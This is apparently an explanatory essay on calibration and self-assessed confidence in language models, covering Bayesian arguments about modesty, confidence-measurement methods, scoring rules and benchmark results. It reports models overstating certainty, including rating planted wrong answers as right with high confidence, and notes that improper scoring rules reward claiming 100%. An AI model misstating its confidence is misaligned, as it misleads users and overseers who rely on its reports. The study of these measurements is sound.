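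Credence 1 is nevertheless weaker than infallibility, because events with probability zero can happen, as in Ding's example of the random number.

Belot (2013), in *Bayesian Orgulity*, discusses a related group of theorems, by which Bayesians who spread their credence over all the available hypotheses are certain that they will converge to the truth. He argues that such results count against Bayesianism as a theory of rationality because they make a sort of arrogance compulsory ("orgulity" is an old word for pride).

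For any forecaster who follows a fixed rule, there is a sequence of weather in which it rains whenever her forecast chance of rain is below 50% and stays dry otherwise. This sequence would ruin her calibration, but coherence requires her to be certain that it won't happen, even if she has no information about the weather. She gives each day's outcome in the sequence a probability of at most ½, so she gives the first 100 days a probability of at most (½)¹⁰⁰, about 1 in 10³⁰, and the whole infinite sequence a probability of zero.

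Elga (2015) replies in *Bayesian humility* that Bayesians can reject *countable additivity*, the rule that the probability that one of an infinite list of exclusive possibilities is true equals the sum of their separate probabilities. This rule excludes a fair lottery over all the whole numbers, since every ticket would have probability zero and yet one must win. The convergence theorems depend on the rule, so a Bayesian who rejects it can doubt that she will reach the truth.

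Elga's reply helps less with calibration than it seems to, because only line 3 of the argument above needs countable additivity. Line 2 alone implies that a coherent forecaster is at least 99% confident that her average error over the next 10,000 days (about 27 years) will be within 5 percentage points of zero. Dropping countable additivity lets her doubt her calibration after infinitely many days, but she must still be very confident about it over the next 10,000.

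In a 2015 reply, Weatherson accepts Belot's argument against agents with precise credences and takes it as a reason to allow imprecise ones, such as "between 20% and 70%". In *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences* (2018), Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues object that Belot's own standard of modesty would require extreme credences about long-run frequencies. They propose that people are modest if new evidence can resolve their disagreements. By that standard Ann and Bob are immodest, since no weather they observe will make them agree. Someone who gave each of their hypotheses a credence of 0.5 would raise Bob's to 0.988 after two dry days.

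This is a better test of modesty than whether a forecaster is certain of her own calibration, because every coherent forecaster is certain of that.

### Can you think that you are usually wrong?

David Lewis argued in 1971 that a rational method of forming beliefs must be *immodest*, meaning that it recommends itself over its rivals. He compared a modest method to a consumer magazine that rates another consumer magazine above itself. Nobody could fully trust that magazine's ratings, including its rating of the other magazine. Credences are immodest under the standard scoring rules, because anyone with a credence of 0.7 expects 0.7 to score better than any other number. Weatherson doubts that rationality requires immodesty.

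Even if it does, an immodest reasoner can have a low opinion of her own accuracy. A person with a credence of 0.5 in every answer to a true-or-false quiz expects to get half of them wrong. She is still immodest because she knows of no other credences that she would expect to do better.

*I Can't Believe I'm Stupid* (Egan and Elga 2005) distinguishes an unreliable faculty, which does not track the truth well, from an anti-reliable one, which tends to be wrong and so does worse than chance. If you learn that your sense of direction is unreliable, you should trust it less, but if you learn that it usually points the wrong way, you should turn round. Once you do, your opinion about which way to go is no longer usually wrong.

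Suppose Professor X, a geologist, finds from Professor Z's record that Z's views on geology are highly inaccurate, and then discovers that she is Z. She cannot coherently keep her views while believing that most of them are false. For a single claim, this follows from the laws of probability. If she knows that her credence in a claim is 0.8, her credence that she is wrong to believe it is 0.2. Similarly, a system with a credence of 0.99 in each of its 100 answers expects one error, so it can assign a probability of at most 2% to 50 or more being wrong.

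This argument assumes that people know their own credences. Christensen (2007), in *Epistemic Self-Respect*, questions the assumption, together with the principle that many philosophers had drawn from it:

P(A | P(A) = n) = n

This principle requires your credence in A to be n on the supposition that your credence in A is n. Christensen imagines psychologists telling him that he probably has a credence of about 0.0001 that he is the Messiah. Because far more people suspect that they are the Messiah than actually are, he puts his probability of being the Messiah below one in a million, even supposing that he has this credence. That seems perfectly rational, but it violates the principle. An ideally rational agent could violate it too, since she isn't entitled to be certain that her beliefs about her own credences are correct.

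The better someone knows her own credences, the harder it is for her to violate the principle coherently. Suppose her credence that tomorrow will be sunny is 0.8. She is 90% sure that this is her credence, and she thinks that sun is only 60% likely if she has that credence. Coherence requires her credence in sun to be between 0.54 and 0.64, so she is incoherent. Christensen adds that the same holds for other people's beliefs. If her husband's credence is also close to 0.8, and she is 90% sure of that, she cannot coherently think him that overoptimistic either. So the apparent duty of self-respect is a duty to take account of evidence, including evidence about what people believe.

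In *Rationally self-ascribed anti-expertise*, Bommarito (2010) argues that people like us are sometimes more rational for thinking of themselves as reliably wrong. That seems right for people who cannot drop a bad habit of thought. Someone who always feels certain that the plane will crash is right to remember how often that feeling has been wrong, even if the feeling doesn't go away.

### How far this applies to a language model

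Gödel's and Löb's theorems do not directly apply to what a language model can claim, because a language model is not a formal theory. The model's answers are not closed under deduction, can contradict one another, and can change from one sample to the next. If developers connect the model to proof-checking software, the theorems do apply to the formal theory the software uses, and the grounds for trusting that theory have to come from outside it.

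Artemov argues that his result removes a supposed logical barrier to AI systems that verify themselves. The result also bears on J. R. Lucas's argument that humans are not machines because we can see the truth of sentences that a consistent machine cannot prove. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lucas's critics reply that people have such sentences of their own. Whether or not Lucas is right, incompleteness has nothing to do with factual errors such as mistaking Sydney for the capital of Australia, and a system could get every capital city right without proving anything about itself.

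Self-reference does prevent any system from answering every yes-or-no question correctly. If a system is asked, "Will you answer 'no' to this question?", answering "yes" is wrong because it didn't answer "no", and answering "no" is wrong because it did. The system can avoid this error by declining to answer.

Dawid's theorem applies only narrowly to language models. A model's token probabilities obey the laws of probability, because multiplying them gives a probability for every possible text. If the model writes a very long text by sampling from these probabilities, tokens it gives an 80% probability will appear about 80% of the time. This would also hold for a model that always wrote "Sydney". The theorem does not extend to text that people wrote, or to the facts that the text is about.

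Nothing guarantees that a model's credences are coherent, either. When someone asks separately about a claim and its negation, the model's two probabilities may add up to more than 100%. If a model says it is 100% certain but changes its answer when a user shows it an atlas, its "100%" was not a credence of 1. That is a good thing, because a credence of 1 would have required it to ignore the atlas.

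## How is a model's judgement of its own correctness measured?

A model that always answers "Sydney" can still have coherent probabilities. To find out whether its confidence is informative about the world, researchers need to know how sure the model was of each answer, as a number, and whether the answer was right. Most benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) can already supply both, according to Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*. But they found no calibration figure in the public reports on nine recent model families.

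### Confidence from token probabilities

The most direct method multiplies the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens of its answer, each given the question and the tokens before it. An answer of three tokens with a probability of 0.9 each gets 0.9³, or 0.729. Long answers therefore get low numbers just for being long. A common correction takes the T-th root for an answer of T tokens. This brings the example back to 0.9, but the result is an average per token, and it is hard to say what it is the probability of.

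"Canberra" and "It's Canberra" still compete for probability here. The problem is worse in translation, which *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense, 2026) studies. If two synonyms are both correct, a model may split its probability between them, so the word it picks looks doubtful when it isn't. High probabilities can mislead too. If a model first reasons in writing and concludes that the capital is Sydney, the token "Sydney" in its final answer will usually have a probability close to 1, however weak the reasoning was.

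Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, avoided the wording problem by using multiple choice. They show the model a question and a proposed answer, ask whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false, and measure the probability the model assigns to (A), which they call P(True). When the proposed answer is the model's own, the method works better if the prompt includes some solved examples and a few of the model's other attempts at the question. Without solved examples, P(True) tends to stay near 50%. It is likely to miss errors that the model would repeat when judging its answer, since whatever in its training led it to answer "Sydney" will probably also lead it to rate "Sydney" as true.

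P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is a model's estimate, given only the question, of the chance that an answer sampled from it will be right. To train a model to make this estimate, Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 of its answers to each of many trivia questions. If 20 of the 30 were right, they trained the model on 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". An extra output layer learned to predict the label.

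A model can be right without knowing the answer, though. Owain Evans suggested the example of asking for a composite number between 1 and 100. A model that picks numbers at random will be right about three times in four, so its P(IK) should be about 0.75 even if it doesn't know what "composite" means. P(IK) also doesn't indicate which of the model's possible answers is right.

### Confidence in words and numbers

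Stated confidence is the easiest measure to collect, because one only has to ask for a percentage along with the answer. This works even when a company keeps its model's token probabilities private, but the number depends on how one asks. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) took 99 trivia answers from each of two models and repeated the request for confidence in different words. In one version, they asked how likely the answer was to be wrong. Depending on the model and the wording, the stated confidence crossed an 80% threshold for between 4% and 9% of the answers, although the answers had not changed.

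They also use the name P(True) for a number that the model writes in reply to a second question, whereas Kadavath and colleagues use it for a token probability. Anyone comparing "P(True)" results has to check which measure each study used.

Researchers have to convert hedging words into numbers to measure the confidence they express. Marashian and colleagues offered models six labels, from "very uncertain" to "very certain", and converted them to 0, 0.2, 0.4 and so on up to 1. These values are a convention, and a person who says "very certain" may well not mean 100%. An unhedged answer such as "It's Canberra" is even harder to convert, because researchers have to decide whether the absence of a hedge counts as certainty.

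All of these methods deal with one answer at a time. In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, people and chatbots instead estimated how many questions in a set they would get right, both before and after answering. That estimate is closer to a claim about all one's answers, but as the forged atlas example showed, it doesn't determine the chance that none is wrong.

### Agreement among samples

Semantic entropy measures how widely a model's sampled answers to a question spread over different meanings. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, used ten answers per question. Suppose seven of them mean Canberra, two Sydney and one Melbourne. The entropy is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.80. *HalluScan* (2026) divides by the largest possible value, here ln 10, which gives 0.35. This score can rank answers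 from steady to unsteady, but it is still not a probability of being wrong, and one must convert it into a probability before checking its calibration.

The method can also group answers incorrectly. Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and some samples gave the full date while others gave only the year. The method counted these as different meanings, so it measured uncertainty where there was probably none.

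A more serious gap is that a wrong answer repeated ten times has an entropy of zero. Farquhar and colleagues say they aim to detect only answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. On a test of common misconceptions, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found semantic entropy only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. Simple agreement has the same problem. One model that Meyer and colleagues tested made nine errors, and in four cases all three extra samples repeated the error. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) points out that entropy also cannot distinguish a steady "I don't know" from a steady "Canberra", because both have low entropy.

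### Abstention

An abstention shows at most that the model's confidence fell below some threshold, and the right threshold depends on the penalty for a mistake. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer loses L points. A model with probability p of being right earns p − (1 − p)L on average by answering, so answering is better than abstaining only if p > L/(1 + L).

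When the penalty L for a wrong answer is 0, as in most benchmarks, guessing is always the best strategy. With L = 1, a model should answer only if it is more than 50% confident, and this threshold rises to 75% with L = 3 and 90% with L = 9. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) proposes stating the penalty in the question, to test whether a model abstains more as the penalty rises. If the penalty isn't stated, it is hard to distinguish a model with too little confidence from one that is cautious about an unknown penalty. The scheme doesn't accommodate hedged answers such as "I would guess Canberra", which are often the most useful replies.

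### Calibration error

Suppose a system answers 100 questions. It assigns 95% confidence to 60 of its answers, and 48 of those are right. It assigns 60% confidence to the other 40, and 24 of those are right.

A *reliability diagram* plots each group's accuracy against its confidence. The points of a calibrated system lie on the diagonal. The 60% group lies on it because 24 of its 40 answers, or 60%, are right. The 95% group lies below it because only 80% of its answers are right. This means the system is overconfident in that group.

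*Expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the size of each group:

ECE = Σ (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy − confidence| = 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09

*RMS calibration error* is the square root of the average squared gap, so large gaps count for more. Here it is √(0.6 × 0.15²), or about 0.116. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a test with 2,500 very hard questions, computes this figure from the confidence models state.

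### Discrimination

The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as how often you would win a bet that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counting half. A score of 1 means every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

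The example has 72 right answers and 28 wrong ones, which makes 2,016 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 48 × 16 = 768 pairs, and the two are tied in another 960. Each tie counts as half, so AUROC is (768 + 480)/2,016, or about 0.62.

One can also plot *accuracy against coverage*, where coverage is the share of questions the system answers if it abstains on those with the lowest confidence. Accuracy is 72% at 100% coverage and rises to 80% at 60% coverage. Farquhar and colleagues summarise such a curve by the area under it.

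### Scores that reward honesty

The *Brier score* is the average of (q − y)², where q is the confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The *log score* is the average of −ln q for right answers and −ln(1 − q) for wrong ones. Lower is better for both.

Both are *proper scoring rules*, which means that a system expects its best score by reporting its actual credence. Suppose its credence in an answer is p and it reports q. Its expected Brier score is

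p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The first term doesn't depend on q, and the second is smallest when q = p. So reporting a q above or below p raises the expected penalty by (q − p)². For the log score, the expected penalty is −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q), and setting its derivative with respect to q to zero again gives q = p.

Some simple rules, such as the plain distance |q − y|, lack this property. If a system's credence is 0.8, its expected penalty is 0.32 if it reports 80%, but only 0.2 if it reports 100%. Under this rule, a system minimizes its expected penalty by reporting 100% for every claim in which its credence is above 0.5.

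The two proper rules differ most in how they penalize confident errors. Under the Brier score, the penalty for a wrong answer is never more than 1. Under the log score, it is 3.0 at 95% confidence, 4.6 at 99%, 6.9 at 99.9% and infinite at 100%. A single wrong answer at 100% confidence therefore makes the average penalty infinite, however many later answers are right.

### One model, several verdicts

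For comparison, a second system gets the same 72 answers right as the system in the example but gives every answer a confidence of 72%. The last column shows the first system with its "95%" relabelled as "80%".

| | 95% on 60 answers, 60% on 40 | 72% on all 100 | 80% on 60 answers, 60% on 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |
| RMS calibration error | 0.116 | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.206 | 0.202 | 0.192 |
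| Log score | 0.653 | 0.593 | 0.569 |
| AUROC | 0.62 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Expected accuracy at 60% coverage | 80% | 72% | 80% |

The system that assigns 72% confidence to every answer beats the original on ECE, RMS error, Brier score and log score. But it doesn't help a user who has time to check only some of the answers decide which to check first. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) mentions this case as a reason to report ECE and AUROC together.

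The Brier score takes account of both properties. As *AugMix* (2019) notes, it is the square of the RMS calibration error plus a term called *refinement*, the average of a(1 − a), where a is the accuracy at each level of confidence. The score is 0.0135 + 0.192 = 0.2055 for the original system and 0 + 0.2016 = 0.2016 for the constant one. The original system is better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones, but its overconfidence gives it a higher, and therefore worse, score.

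Relabelling can fix overconfidence if the new labels stay accurate on new questions, but it cannot make the constant system give its right answers higher confidence than its wrong ones. This is a reason to give AUROC more weight than it gets from Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, who call it less useful for deployment. They motivate calibration with two imagined models that are both right 90% of the time, only one of which flags its errors. But a model with that accuracy would be perfectly calibrated if it reported 90% confidence in every answer, and it would not flag any of its errors.

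These metrics also differ in how well they detect a false claim of certainty. Suppose a system gives 100 answers, each with 100% confidence, and 99 are right. Its ECE and Brier score are both 0.01, which look excellent. If it had given 99% confidence each time, its Brier score would have been 0.0099, almost the same. Only the log score clearly separates the two cases, at 0.056 for 99% confidence and infinity for 100%. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns that uniformly high confidence can produce a deceptively low ECE when accuracy is high. Anyone who applies the log score to stated confidences has to decide how to treat "100%". Treating it as 99.9% caps the penalty for a wrong answer at 6.9, and treating it as 99% caps it at 4.6, so this choice can change which model scores better.

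A model can also score well for its confidence while giving bad answers. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that answered every question wrongly, with 0% confidence, would have no calibration error. Its Brier score would be perfect too. A model that was always right but reported 0% confidence would have a calibration error of 100%.

### Scoring a model that may abstain

AA-Omniscience is a set of factual questions from the company Artificial Analysis, originally 6,000 of them. The prompt tells the model to answer only if it is confident. For c right answers, p partly right ones, i wrong ones and a abstentions, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, define

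net score = 100 × (c − i)/(c + p + i + a)
hallucination rate = i/(p + i + a).

The original paper calls the first of these the Omniscience Index. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* calls it the "net score" and keeps the definition of the hallucination rate.

If the system in the example answers all 100 questions, its net score is 72 − 28 = 44 and its hallucination rate is 28/28, or 100%. If it abstains on the 40 questions where its confidence is 60%, its hallucination rate falls to 12/52, or 23%, but its net score also falls, to 48 − 12 = 36. Each of those 40 answers was more likely to be right than wrong, so by this score the system should have given them. A penalty of 3 points for each wrong answer reverses the order: answering everything scores 72 − 84 = −12, and abstaining on the 40 scores 48 − 36 = 12.

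The "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right, including those it didn't answer. It is easy to misread as the share of all answers that are wrong. A system that answers 100 questions and gets 99 right has a hallucination rate of 100%. One that abstains on every question has a rate of 0% and a net score of 0, which would have put it fourth out of the 36 models in the original test.

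### How many faultless answers are enough?

Suppose a system has answered n questions without a single mistake. If its error rate is e and its errors are independent, the chance of such a run is (1 − e)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of e at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − e)ⁿ = 0.05, so e = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

If a system answers 100 questions without a mistake, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that its error rate is under about 3%. After 300 correct answers, the upper bound falls to about 1%, because about one in twenty systems with a 1% error rate would also answer all 300 correctly. A single error in the 300 raises the bound to about 1.6%.

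No finite test can reduce the bound on a system's error rate to zero, and a claim about a whole list requires a long test. For a list of 100 answers, the error rate must be as low as 0.05%, and to show this a system would have to answer about 6,000 questions without a mistake. For a list of 1,000 answers, it would have to answer about 60,000.

A Bayesian calculation is no more encouraging. Suppose you initially consider every error rate from 0 to 1 equally likely, and then see 300 correct answers. The probability that the next answer is correct is 301/302, or 99.7%, but the probability that the next 300 are all correct is 301/601, or about 50%.

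The rule applies separately to each level of confidence. If a system reports 99% confidence for only 20 of its answers and all 20 are right, the data support only the claim that its error rate for such answers is under 14%. The rule also assumes that errors are independent. If 300 answers all come from one atlas, they provide little more evidence about whether the atlas is a forgery than a handful would.

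### Bins

The example had only two levels of confidence. Real systems produce many, so researchers have to sort them into bins to compare confidence with accuracy. Bins that are too wide hide calibration errors. Suppose a system gives 50 answers with 81% confidence and gets 90% of them right, then gives another 50 with 89% confidence and gets 80% right. In a single bin from 80% to 90%, the average confidence and the accuracy are both 85%, so the ECE is 0. If each group has its own bin, the ECE is 0.09.

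Bins with too few answers inflate the ECE. If a perfectly calibrated system's confidences are all close to 80% and we sort its answers into bins of ten, each bin's accuracy will differ from 80% by about 10 percentage points on average, by chance alone. The ECE would be about 0.10, slightly higher than that of the overconfident system in the example.

Researchers don't agree on a remedy. Terranova and colleagues use bins of equal width, whereas Kadavath and colleagues put the same number of predictions in each bin. *AugMix* uses bins of 100 predictions. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) compared many such variants and found that the choice between equal widths and equal numbers was among those that mattered most. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) adds bins for as long as accuracy keeps rising from each bin to the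 next. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) averages over nearby confidences instead of using bins. The Brier and log scores need no bins, which is a good reason to report at least one of them.

### Faulty answer keys

If 5% of the answers in an answer key are wrong, a system that is always right and 99% confident will appear to be right only 95% of the time, so it will look overconfident even though it is slightly underconfident. Meyer and colleagues found an error in the key to their trivia questions, which credited the tennis player Jimmy Connors with ten Grand Slam titles instead of eight. Checking every answer marked wrong raised one model's accuracy by about four points and the other's by three. They didn't check the answers marked right, so a wrong answer that matched an error in the key would still have counted as right.

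The problem is worse in hard tests because few people can check the answers. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) used experts and models to check the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam. They passed 668 unchanged, revised 1,143, and could not settle the other 689. On questions where the problem or its answer had been wrong, the accuracy of eight models rose by 30 to 40 percentage points on average after the revision.

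Automatic graders also make mistakes. In a small test with biographies, Meyer and colleagues had a model check claims against Wikipedia. It marked 20 claims as contradicted, and the researchers overruled it on 15. Such mistakes limit how well a test can support the claim that a system makes no errors. If the answer key is wrong 1% of the time, the test cannot show that the system's error rate is below 1%, however many questions it has.

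### Different questions, different results

The choice of questions can make a calibrated model look overconfident. Humanity's Last Exam accepted questions with exact answers only if several leading models got them wrong. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 1,000 answers with 95% confidence and gets 50 of them wrong. On a test made up of just those 50 questions, it would show 95% confidence and 0% accuracy. The effect is strongest for the models used to filter the questions, and weaker for others that make different mistakes. Similarly, most models' net scores on AA-Omniscience fell when Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, although the models had not changed.

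A model's accuracy on one kind of question may not carry over to another. Kalai and colleagues note that models rarely get country capitals wrong, because capitals appear many times in the training data, but do badly on facts such as an obscure person's birthday, which may appear only once. Hundreds of correct answers about capitals would therefore be very weak evidence that a model is right about birthdays.

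Discrimination can remain good on a new kind of task even when calibration doesn't. Kadavath and colleagues trained a model to predict P(IK) on trivia, then tested it on arithmetic. Its predictions separated the problems it could solve from those it couldn't very well, with an AUROC of 0.93, but their Brier score was a mediocre 0.19. After training on several kinds of task, including arithmetic, the Brier score fell to 0.04. On a task that asks for the missing last word of a passage, the version trained only on trivia gave low values to nearly everything. Its Brier score was 0.43, worse than the 0.25 that a constant answer of 50% would have scored.

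## How often are language models right when they say they are certain?

Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that large language models could partly judge whether their own answers were right. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) showed that the model's calibration got worse after post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Recent tests mostly rely on the confidence a model states, and the results depend heavily on the questions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was right slightly more often than its stated confidence implied on one set of trivia questions and far less often on another.

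### Answers given with near certainty

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models from 2024 and 2025 to give a probability that each answer was correct. The stated probabilities averaged 88%, but 79% of the answers were correct.

| Questions | Model | Average confidence | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| True-or-false trivia | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.4% | 84.9% |
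| True-or-false trivia | OpenAI o3 | 82.6% | 86.1% |
| Science trivia | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.4% | 97.6% |
| Logic from a law school entrance test | DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 95.3% |
| Logic from a law school entrance test | Llama 3.1 8B | 88.8% | 33.7% |
| Reading from a college entrance test | Claude Sonnet 4 | 82.6% | 98.8% |

The first row comes close to a direct test of claims of certainty. Gemini 2.5 Pro's confidence averaged 99.35% over 2,503 questions, so it should have made about 16 mistakes. It made about 378. An average can hide some unsure answers, but in this case not many:

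1. The average is only 0.65 percentage points short of 100%. Any answer below 90% confidence falls short by more than 10 points, so at most 6.5% of the answers can have been below 90%.
2. Of all the answers, 15.1% were wrong. Even if every answer below 90% confidence was wrong, that leaves at least 8.6% of all answers that were wrong and had a confidence of 90% or more.
3. So at least 9% of the answers that the model gave with 90% confidence or more were wrong, although its average confidence in them was above 99%.

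Faulty or ambiguous questions may explain part of the gap. All five reasoning models in the study (models that work through a problem in writing before they answer) got between 83% and 86% of the questions right, and flawed questions could produce a ceiling like that. But o3's stated confidence on the same questions was 83%, slightly below its accuracy, so the questions did not make overconfidence unavoidable.

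In another test, Michael and colleagues gave the models ready-made answers, about half of them deliberately wrong, with a short passage to check them against. The prompt told each model that the answers were its own and asked how likely they were to be right. Claude Sonnet 4's confidence averaged 96%, although only 52% of the answers were right. By the same arithmetic as before, at least a third of the answers it rated at 80% or more were wrong. The average for o3 was 54%, close to the share of answers that were right.

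### Hard questions and easy ones

People are also overconfident on average. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people are overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, which is called the *hard-easy effect*. The simplest explanation is that confidence follows accuracy only loosely, so when questions get harder, accuracy falls further than confidence.

To look for this effect in models, Michael and colleagues needed questions that differed only in difficulty. They gave the models an American's sex and current age and asked at what age the person would die. They also asked for the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official life tables give the actual probability. On average, the models estimated a 34% chance of being within one year, when the true figure was 10%. They estimated an 81% chance of being within 20 years, when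 the true figure was 92%.

The reasoning models' estimates were much more accurate than the others'. They averaged 53.5% when the true figure was 54.2%, while the other models' estimates averaged 66.5% when the true figure was 52.8%. Some reasoning models had probably memorised the life tables, since about 71% of the responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro showed strong evidence of it. Memorisation cannot be the whole explanation, because Claude Sonnet 3.7's responses showed almost no such evidence, yet its estimates averaged 53% when the true figure was 54.5%.

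The hard-easy effect makes it misleading to call a model simply "overconfident". A test of easy questions can make the same model look modest.

### Humanity's Last Exam

The hardest widely used test of this kind is Humanity's Last Exam, which the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium describe in a *Nature* paper of January 2026, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. Nearly 1,000 experts from more than 500 institutions competed for $500,000 in prizes by writing questions that leading models could not answer. They made over 70,000 attempts, of which about 13,000 succeeded, and expert reviewers and the organisers cut these to 2,500. One question asks how many paired tendons a particular small bone in a hummingbird supports. Mathematics makes up 41% of the test.

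The models had to give a confidence between 0% and 100% with each answer. Seven of the eight models in the *Nature* paper had an RMS calibration error above 70%. OpenAI's GPT-4o got 2.7% of the questions right and had an error of 89%, the same as if it had given a confidence of about 92% for every answer. GPT-5 got 25.3% right and had an error of 50%, equivalent to giving a confidence of about 75% for every answer.

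Filtering the questions exaggerates the overconfidence of the models that the organisers used as filters. But Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, which came out after the test, still had errors of 72% and 75%, though they probably share many of the older models' mistakes. Faulty answer keys also made all the models look worse than they were.

Accuracy has risen quickly since then. Gemini 3 Pro Preview led with 38.3% in January 2026, according to the University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026). *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 later reached 53%, even though it refused to answer 9% of the questions.

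Rising accuracy lowers the calibration error even if a model has learned nothing about its own limits. A model that always claims 90% confidence has an error of 87% if it gets 3% of the questions right, and 37% if it gets 53% right. To see whether models are getting better at judging themselves, one has to compare models with similar accuracy. Such models can differ greatly in how much they claim to know. On Scale AI's leaderboard of August 2025, one model got 21.6% right with a calibration error of 72%, while another got 20.3% right with an error of 34%.

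### When models may decline to answer

The prompt in AA-Omniscience tells models to answer only when they are confident, so every answer implies confidence, although models are not asked to state how confident they are. The questions cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software, and the models cannot look anything up. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The right answer is 24.8 million Btu per short ton, and "25" counts as partly right.

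In the first results, from November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, so the other 33 gave at least as many wrong answers as right ones. Claude 4.1 Opus led with a net score of 4.8. The table shows results derived from published figures, which come from Jackson and colleagues for November 2025, *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* for a second round of results, and Artificial Analysis for version 1.1. The last column gives wrong answers as a share of all right and wrong answers, leaving out partly right ones.

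| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Wrong when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high), November 2025 | 39% | 49% | 81% | 56% |
| Grok 4, November 2025 | 39% | 39% | 64% | 50% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus, November 2025 | 36% | 31% | 48% | 46% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku, November 2025 | 16% | 22% | 26% | 58% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, second round | 54% | 40% | 88% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, second round | 43% | 33% | 58% | 43% |
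| Claude Fable 5.2, version 1.1, late 2026 | 79% | 12% | 57% | 13% |

A model's hallucination rate is a poor guide to how far its answers can be trusted. Claude 4.5 Haiku's rate was less than a third of GPT-5's, but when the two models answered, they were wrong about equally often. Haiku abstained much more, but it could also answer far fewer questions correctly, so the few answers it gave were more often wrong than right. Jackson and colleagues class it among the more reliable models, but it is more reliable only in that it abstains more often.

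Claude Fable 5.2 leads version 1.1 with 79% of the questions right and a net score of 67, so it must have got about 12% wrong. The remaining 9% were partly right answers or abstentions. When it committed to an answer, it was right about 87% of the time. This is a large improvement on the models of 2025, especially as version 1.1 leaves out questions that had become too easy. But if errors are independent, a system that is right 87% of the time has about a one in a million chance of getting 100 answers all right.

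Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, about 4%. It gave wrong answers to at most 4% of all questions, a third as many as Fable 5.2. It also knew less, or at least answered fewer questions. Versions of Fable 5.2 have the three highest net scores (67, 65 and 64), so Carbon's was 64 or lower. With a hallucination rate of 4%, that means it got at most about 66% of the questions right.

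The most accurate model need not be the best at withholding wrong answers, because withholding them depends on how well the model can tell its doubtful answers from its good ones and how much doubt it will accept before it abstains. On average, a model raises its net score by giving any answer that is more likely to be right than wrong. Suppose Carbon got 60% of the questions right, and therefore 1.6% wrong. Its net score would be 58, well below Fable 5.2's 67. If each wrong answer lost three points, Carbon would score 55 and Fable 5.2 only 43. Someone looking up drug doses should probably prefer Carbon, and someone who will check every answer anyway should prefer Fable 5.2.

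A low rate does not always reflect good judgement either. A small model, LFM3-1.7B, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%. If a model with that rate got 5% of the questions right, it would get 7.6% wrong, so most of the answers it gave would be wrong.

### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

Claims of certainty should be safest on questions that almost anyone can answer. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 such tasks, arranged in groups of four closely related variants. One task is to count the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The top five models got 96% to 98% right on a single attempt. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and all the variants in a group.

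About three quarters of the wrong answers came from mistakes in reading images, and more reasoning helped much less with these than with text. Kelly and colleagues chose tasks partly because a leading model would be surprising to see fail at them, so the failure rate for ordinary easy questions is probably lower. Still, a model that has just answered an easy question correctly may well get a slightly different version wrong.

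### Newer models and a human volunteer

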